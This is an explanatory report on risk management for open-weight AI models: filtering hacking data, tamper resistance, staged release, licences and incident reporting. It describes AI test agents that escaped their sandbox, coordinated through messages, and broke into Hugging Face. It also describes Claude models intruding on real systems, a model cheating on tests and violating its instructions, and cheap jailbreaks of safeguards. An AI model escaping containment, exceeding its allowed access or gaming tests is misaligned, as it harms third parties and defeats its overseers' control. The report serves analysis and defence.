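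Developers of both open-weight and closed models have adopted filtering of harmful content from training data to some extent. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned it. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers that mentioned it had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

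Moonshot disclosed more than that when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During development, the company had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising with further training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material mixed into the general data of a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

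It then compared the two versions on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
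| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores of V4.1-Flash and K3. Filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without it, the model would have gained 57 points over K3, so filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

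Even that effect is uncertain. The four percentages exactly match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21. If the test was that small, the filtered model solved only two fewer tasks, which could easily be chance.

One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A programmer who can read unfamiliar code, find a mistake and work out what the program does next has most of the skills needed to exploit the mistake. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Cutting its hacking ability much further would probably have made it worse at programming, and Moonshot sells it largely as a coding model.

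The timing of the filtering may also have limited its effect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model started with whatever security knowledge K3 already contained. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training. The two results therefore do not prove that hacking is harder to filter than biology, although hacking's overlap with programming makes this plausible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem.

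*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not aim to make the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On the company's own test, K3.1 Pro also scored below the open model V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. The cuts to its hacking ability therefore met Moonshot's aim, though perhaps by a margin of one task.

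K3.1 Pro may be at least as risky as the more capable closed models, because it can run without their filters and account checks. The 81% is also a lower limit, because someone could train the released model further on security tasks.

Filtering a skill out of a model also takes it away from people who would use it well. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. That work requires the same ability to find flaws that attackers need. A closed developer can give the full ability only to approved defenders, while an open-weight developer has to choose one level for everyone.

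The decision may not have been entirely about safety. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. Still, Moonshot gave outsiders a comparison with and without filtering. Maier calls such comparisons rare and suggests that both open and closed developers could be asked to report them.

### Tamper-resistant training and its measurement

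Tamper-resistant training leaves some or all of the hazardous knowledge in the model but tries to make it hard to recover. In one approach, the developer simulates harmful retraining during development and adjusts the weights until that retraining has little effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented such a method as the first to withstand the paper's demanding tests.

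The method did worse in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), among others, as finding that it held up poorly against further training. The method also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

The original tests may still have been careful, because a durability test covers only the attacks the testers tried. Different training data or settings may succeed where those attacks failed, so the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could recover. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of their own experiments and expect other attacks to recover more from their filtered models.

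A safeguard's side effects can make it look stronger than it is. A model that has lost fluency may fail a test of hazardous knowledge because it now answers everything badly. Testers therefore need to measure ordinary abilities as well.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On the standard biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices together. Results on the two versions sometimes differed. For example, tampering with the filtered models' internal states raised their scores on multiple choice but not on the other version, perhaps because it improved their guessing rather than their knowledge.

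Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different amounts of data and training. Developers' model cards rarely help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that the cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing power it used for filtering.

The same paper argues that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase the training and data that tampering requires. A useful claim that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant" therefore includes the amount and kind of training it withstood, so that readers can compare this with what a likely attacker could do.

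### Classifiers and licences

A companion safety classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. One example is Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download. Such a classifier can do the same job as the filter on a closed service, but whoever runs the main model decides whether to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes these tools as very valuable to publish with open-weight models but trivial for users to disable.

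In the invented example above, a school that installed a classifier as good as the server's filter would cut its rate of harmful answers from 20% back to 1%. An attacker would leave the classifier out, and the rate would stay at 20%. Companion classifiers therefore protect well-meaning businesses and their customers, but they do not stop deliberate misuse on private machines.

Hosting companies can apply server-side safeguards to some uses of open-weight models. Many users depend on a host to run the largest of these models, and a host can run a classifier for all its customers. The developer can require a classifier only through the licence, and a determined user can look for a host that doesn't run one.

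How well a licence works also depends on who is using the model. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence. An established company is likely to follow such terms because it has contracts and a reputation to protect. Hosting companies sell their services openly, so their violations are easier to notice. Someone planning a crime has little reason to obey the licence.

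### Controls that need the server

The safeguards on a closed service support one another. Filters examine each request and answer, while monitoring can find patterns across many requests, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking parts. The provider can ban accounts based on what monitoring finds, and identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open another account.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that developers cannot enforce access rules or controls on inputs and outputs when people run the weights themselves. A developer could check identities before allowing a download, but any approved user could then pass the weights on.

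In several studies, closed models behaved harmfully after being fine-tuned through services their developers sell. But the developer can respond by monitoring fine-tuning jobs, rejecting suspicious data or withdrawing the service.

Developers can also replace a flawed model on their own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

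## How access is widened in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides before each one whether to go ahead. While the model runs only on its own servers, an open-weight developer can still use filters and account checks, which it loses once it publishes the weights. Closed developers also release models in stages, but they never have to publish the weights.

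### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the model's text was and how well people could detect it. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

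Two graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI's final delay kept little from the public. Each stage of GPT-2's release permanently gave the public a larger model, whereas developers in 2026 usually keep the same model and change who can use it and how.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The central trade-off is between controlling risk, which is easier near the closed end, and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. Solaiman also found that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on openness tended to release theirs.

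### How closed developers do it

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products with different levels of access, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to any customer. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can offer both because it runs the model and decides which safeguards apply to which customer.

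OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes registration as a permanent condition for using the OpenAI and Anthropic models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

Developers can also withdraw access to a hosted model after releasing it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that the order was based on national security and that every customer lost access. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare.

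Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after the order and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). After that, no government could have withdrawn the model. Z.ai emphasized this contrast in its announcement, which promised "radical openness" and objected to frontier AI that a few people could revoke at any moment.

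The June order is good evidence that a recall is possible, but not that it made anyone safer. Withdrawing a model doesn't erase the flaws its users have already found, and this withdrawal cut off defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic also didn't choose to withdraw the model. Keeping a model on a server gives control to the developer and to any government that can order the developer to act.

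### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Two months later, on August 14, 2026, Z.ai also held back weights when it announced GLM-5.3, saying they would follow in two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a passage that traeai quotes, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said that selected security partners would evaluate the model first.

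ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a detached observer, but other releases fit the claim. GLM-5.3's delay was less unusual for its length than for the reason given, since Z.ai hosted GLM-5.2 for three days before publishing its weights and Moonshot planned an eleven-day interval for Kimi K3.

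Hosting a model before releasing its weights can simply be good marketing. Z.ai put a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha without saying who had made it. Brand and Lambert (2026) describe in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* how users spent days guessing its origin, which built interest before Z.ai claimed the model and released the weights.

#### The cyber scores

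In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later training that shapes a finished base model's skills and behaviour. Under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai writes that the model's cyber ability developed faster than it expected. "Emergent" could mislead, since Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. DeepLearning.AI describes a narrower surprise, which is that a model Z.ai wanted to be better at finding flaws also became much better at exploiting them.

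The card compares GLM-5.3 with other models on three tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known bugs in real programs. ExploitBench measures how far it gets towards a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym counts how many of 869 exploitation tasks it solves.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym, two-hour limit (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 29 |
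| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 105 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 216 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is small and comes from a single run. On the two exploitation tests, it scored far above Kimi K3 but well below the American models. Z.ai tested its own model and adjusted ExploitGym's two-hour limit for each model's usual speed, so the limit does not equal two hours of actual time.

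Anthropic's tests also found a large advance. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a copy of a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

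#### Who had access in the meantime

Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks. Axios describes a tiered programme that admitted only selected security partners, and ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) also describes a limited release. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that Z.ai's coding subscribers could use the model from the first day, and DeepLearning.AI lists subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Perhaps the partners had fewer restrictions than ordinary subscribers. If so, the delay limited how people could use the model more than it limited who could use it.

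Z.ai also launched a public register of security flaws that its GLM models had helped find. On August 18 it contained 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and Z.ai rated 1,097 of the findings critical or high. The security company Clouditera submitted 56% of the findings. Others came from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from the security company NSFOCUS. These teams may overlap with the partners who tested GLM-5.3, but the register covers work with GLM models generally. Z.ai also began offering OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities.

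#### What changed before publication

At launch, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, although noze gives the date as August 25. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities.

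The model card gives no results from this evaluation and lists no changes to the model during the two weeks. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) accepts that Z.ai strengthened the safeguards as promised, but concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. A comparison of the model before and after the delay would have helped. Moonshot published a similar comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights also came out some days after the hosted version.

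Later tests showed that, whatever Z.ai changed, the published model's safeguards could not withstand a determined attacker. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. Even weak refusals may be an improvement on GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in SaferAI's test, but the two tests were different.

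### Two readings of the GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but gave GLM-5.3 its own licence with one extra condition. A company that sells access to models as a service and has group revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. noze's *GLM-5.3* lists exceptions for products that build the model into particular features and for services that only pass requests on to another host.

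The condition could improve safety by restoring some of the control that a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. A large cloud company might offer GLM-5.3 to millions of users, and unlike Z.ai, it could filter their requests and close their accounts. A review could require it to do both. Large companies are also the most likely to obey a licence.

But revenue is a poor measure of risk, because neither a small host with no filters nor a criminal with a private copy needs a review. The licence also lets Z.ai decide the scope and method of the review, so a cloud company cannot tell in advance what it must do to pass.

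The clause also makes commercial sense because Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 itself, and the largest cloud companies are the competitors best placed to undercut it. Z.ai can use the review to delay them or turn them away. Brand and Lambert see the clause as part of a wider trend among leading Chinese developers. Moonshot requires companies that host or fine-tune Kimi K3 for others to make a commercial agreement, and MiniMax requires one for its M3 model above a revenue threshold. Google and Meta have instead moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

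Z.ai kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, which is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one, because a smaller model may be both less dangerous and less valuable. Published review criteria would be evidence of a safety motive, and a fee for approval would be evidence of a commercial one. Z.ai may have had both motives.

### Thinking Machines and the Inkling models

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, proposes a more general approach to staging. At each step, the developer should choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, taking into account both the model and the people and organisations that would have to defend against its misuse. The steps do not have to end with published weights, but a model that is too risky today may become safe to publish once defences improve.

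The table sets out the stages the company suggests, with publication added at the end.

| Stage | Who gets access | Purpose | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Trusted defenders | Find weaknesses and patch software | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| Study of the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Learn how safeguards fail | Yes, if the weights stay on controlled machines |
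| Monitored public use | Any customer | See how people try to misuse the model | Yes |
| Published weights | Anyone | Private use, adaptation and independent study | No |

In hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar stage, customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay with the provider, which can monitor the work and withdraw access. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access. The company also sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage as well as a safety argument for it.

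Before releasing its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, because neither was at the frontier. It tested them in three ways and did not base the release on a long series of stages.

Thinking Machines' own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful prompts that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested those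 versions.

The company found no dangerous abilities beyond those of models people could already download, even in the altered versions. It also considered whether the models' handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make existing abilities easier to misuse. Its public account of testing is fuller than the one Z.ai gave for GLM-5.3, but it contains no scores, so readers cannot see how close the comparisons were. It also relies mainly on marginal risk, so the baseline moves as new models are released.

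Decisions about widening access will get harder if Thinking Machines' models approach the frontier. The company says it has not settled what evidence should allow a move to the next stage or what should stop one. It plans a more detailed framework with stop conditions. DeepSeek's policy goes further by requiring separate approval to publish weights.

### Why publication differs from the earlier stages

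While a developer controls access to a model, it can act on what it learns about it. If defenders find that the model is unexpectedly good at attacking hospital software, for example, the developer can restrict it, retrain it or give the makers of that software more time. Once the developer publishes the weights, the same discovery can still help defenders, but the developer can no longer keep the model from attackers.

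Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately before telling the public. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an ordinary disclosure concerns a known flaw that the maker can repair, while a model may later find more flaws in programs that nobody checked during the private period. Early access helps most if defenders start with the software that would do the most damage if it failed.

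A month with little misuse on a monitored service is also only weak evidence that private copies of the model will be safe after its weights are published. Customers of the hosted service know that the provider may be watching, filters stop some attempts at misuse, and people planning serious crimes have good reason to wait for the weights.

Published weights also spread quickly. By September 2, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times, according to noze, and one set of compressed copies had another 74,000 downloads. Cornelißen considers hardware the real barrier, since the smallest compressed version takes up 217 GB, and argues that anyone who can afford a machine to run it could already have paid for access to Z.ai's service. The point about cost is fair, but a private copy also lets its user avoid monitoring and bans, which matters more to an attacker than to most other users.

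### What two weeks can achieve

In two weeks, a developer can check whether simple prompts get around the model's refusals, run another short round of safety training, and warn the maintainers of important software. It can also find failures that happen fairly often.

Suppose 100 partners each use a model 20 times a day for 14 days, or 28,000 times in all. Together they would have a 94% chance of seeing a dangerous failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, but less than a 3% chance of seeing one that happens once in a million. After release, if the model were used a million times a day, the rarer failure would happen about once a day.

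Independent evaluation usually takes longer. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights came out. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 20 days after that model's release, and described the model as the most cyber-capable with open weights. Anthropic published its own assessment on September 29. A month later, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular had seen GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions. These findings all came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish. Earlier access might have changed that, though a thorough outside review would still have been difficult to finish in a fortnight.

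Repairing software takes longer still. Four days into the delay, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 findings in its register and kept the rest under embargo. Maintainers may already have been working on many of the embargoed findings, so these figures do not measure repairs. But Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, more than six times as long as Z.ai's delay. Users then have to install the fix.

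Checking the findings also takes skilled people. CyberGym describes an experiment in which AI agents caused 759 crashes in patched versions of 60 programs. Only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions, and manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. A better model may produce fewer false leads, but it can produce far more reports than maintainers have time to read.

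Defenders had far longer than two weeks to prepare for models like GLM-5.3, since GLM-5.2 had trailed closed models by four to seven months in AISI's tests. Another two weeks would add only about a tenth to that time. Z.ai's delay therefore mattered less to defenders than their access to the earlier closed models. Defenders without that access, including many outside the United States, had much less warning.

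A longer delay has drawbacks. Hospitals, banks and others that cannot send their code to an outside service have to wait for a model they could run themselves, and a competitor may publish a similar one first. Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If he is right, a few more weeks would only postpone the problem unless defenders used the time well.

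Z.ai announced the release date before its partners had finished evaluating the model. It could have postponed the release if they had found something serious, but it did not say what finding would have made it do so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the partners' results could have changed the decision to release the model or could only have led to changes in the model before it came out.

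## How incidents are found, reported and repaired

An incident is an event, during testing or use, in which a model causes or nearly causes harm. Someone has to notice it, work out which model and which people were behind it, tell those affected, and repair the damage. The developer of a hosted model can often do all of this itself, but other people usually have to do most of it when the model has been downloaded.

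### From detection to repair

If a criminal uses a hosted model to write password-stealing software, the provider's monitoring may flag the requests, and its records connect them to an account. The provider can then close the account, pass what it knows to the police, and adjust its filters to block similar requests from all customers.

If the criminal runs a downloaded model instead, its developer has no requests to monitor. A victim or a security company will probably be the first to notice, and they will not be able to tell from the stolen passwords which model wrote the software. The developer may never hear about the case, and most of the repair happens on the victims' systems.

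Many cases fall between these two. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes how one organisation may create an open-weight model, another distribute it, a third fine-tune it and a fourth build it into a product. A company that hosts the model may have records as good as a closed developer's, but the model's creator cannot see them unless the host shares them.

Businesses can also monitor the models they run. Uber has published parts of a system that reconstructs what its AI agents did, from the first prompt to the final action. The system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Tools like this help honest businesses find accidents, whether the model is open or closed.

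Closed developers also miss incidents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three expert workshops run by CAISI and a review of 87 papers. Participants said companies have little incentive to report incidents and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Some did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said many organisations do not check whether people break their terms of service. Activity logs can also contain personal data that a company may not legally share.

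Rao and colleagues list the effects of open-weight models after release as a separate difficulty. One participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many incidents open-weight and closed developers each miss.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the agents' hacking skills and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

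The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they found a route through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for solutions to their test tasks, ran code on 41 of its production machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
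|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its package server, and shuts the server down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
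| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | OpenAI gets another alert about activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |

A closed developer can fail to recognise an incident even when it has all the records it needs. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, although OpenAI had earlier warnings that its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response. Its incident response leaders had not understood that the agents were leaving one another messages on the package server and sharing what they found.

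According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack through a monitoring system that uses language models to separate serious security signals from routine ones. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

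Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than days, and the log, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

At that point, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Ordinary digital traces linked the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI found credentials that its agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. The same kinds of traces could identify someone attacking with a private copy of an open-weight model, but investigators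 would be less likely to get the attacker's help.

Hugging Face then closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by July 23, and stopped training and running the research model on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every copy in use, even though it had never released the model. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

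OpenAI's first announcements were short. On July 29, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven-point update, which promised more after an internal review. According to Breached.company, by August 26 accounts had also been published by JFrog, which makes the package server, and by METR and Redwood Research, which investigated on site without payment. These accounts agree on the technical evidence and correct the early impression that a single agent had carried out the attack over a weekend.

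### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

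Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These disclosures were voluntary to different degrees. OpenAI disclosed its involvement a day after finding the link, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and knew that OpenAI was involved, so staying silent would have been difficult. OpenAI's later account of the warnings it missed in May and June is better evidence of openness, because few outsiders could have known about them. Anthropic published its own assessment, but its first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when other developers had good reason to check their records. A further Claude incident came to light through British government testers. A confirmation like Meta's or Google's is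 weaker evidence of a voluntary norm than an announcement, because it may be a reply to a question.

### No incident, no visibility or no report

None of these disclosures came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. They may have informed a regulator or published a notice that attracted little attention, so this alone does not show that they hide incidents.

Developers of open-weight models may have had no incident to report. The leading open-weight models have trailed closed ones in hacking skills, so they may have been less able to break out of a test. Their developers may also have run fewer such tests or isolated them better.

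The developer may also have been unable to see the incident. Stanford HAI notes that no central source shows how widely open models are used, because people can run them on any suitable machine. Download counts show how many copies people took, but not what they did with them.

The third is that the developer knew and kept quiet. Only this would be evidence of a weaker disclosure norm.

An example with invented numbers shows how visibility can distort a comparison. Suppose two developers' models are each involved in 50 serious incidents a year. The closed developer notices 30 and reports half of them, so 15 become public. The open-weight developer notices four and also reports half, so two become public. The two are equally willing to report, but the closed developer appears to have over seven times as many incidents.

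Before it publishes a model's weights, an open-weight developer has the same access to its model and records as a closed developer, so lack of visibility is a poor explanation for not reporting incidents during its own tests. Z.ai also used ExploitGym to test GLM-5.3. If one of its agents had escaped, Z.ai could have discovered and reported it as easily as OpenAI. Test incidents are therefore a fairer basis for comparing the two groups than misuse after release.

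### Reporting a flaw to the developer

Outsiders often find a flaw before anyone uses it to cause harm, but they may struggle to report it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes reporting channels that are hard to find and that each ask for different information. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

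Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires researchers who find security flaws in the company's systems to avoid unnecessary harm and to keep a finding confidential until they agree with the company on how to disclose it. The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow these rules in good faith, but it pays no rewards.

The policy covers flaws in the company's services and infrastructure but not reports about its models' safety, which go to a separate address. The legal protection is therefore clearest for someone who finds a way into the company's servers, and there is no equally detailed process for reporting a way to make Inkling help with a dangerous task. This division makes some sense because the company can repair its own servers but not every downloaded copy of a model.

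Developers also find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's policy is to report such flaws privately to the software's maker and avoid public trackers by default. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog about the first server flaw its agents had used. Two days later, the agents got back onto the internet by other means. Reporting the flaw promptly helped JFrog repair its product, but it did not address the agents' behaviour that had exposed the flaw.

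### Sharing what companies learn

TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) describes the alliance as a response to recent breaches involving autonomous AI. On August 4, members of the alliance published their draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. SAFE is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation, which lets people report safety problems in confidence so that others can learn from them.

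SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish advice. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reports a proposed 72-hour deadline for notifying customers. The draft would also give companies four business days to report to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits.

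The near-miss reports could be especially useful. On Sunday, July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over its package server. With a four-business-day deadline, its report would have been due on July 9, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The report could have warned other companies running similar tests, though it might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI did not yet know the agents' next target.

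The draft covers developers, cloud providers, businesses that run AI systems and operators of critical infrastructure. This suits open-weight models, because the organisation that runs a model can report an incident its developer never saw. The Linux Foundation also wants independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. But SAFE was still a proposal in August, with no launch date and no way to submit a report. Because its drafters want to avoid enforcement, it is unclear what would happen to a member that missed a deadline.

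Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information confidentially. In a brief, the Forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. Members can warn one another about a new jailbreak without producing a report that a regulator or the public can see.

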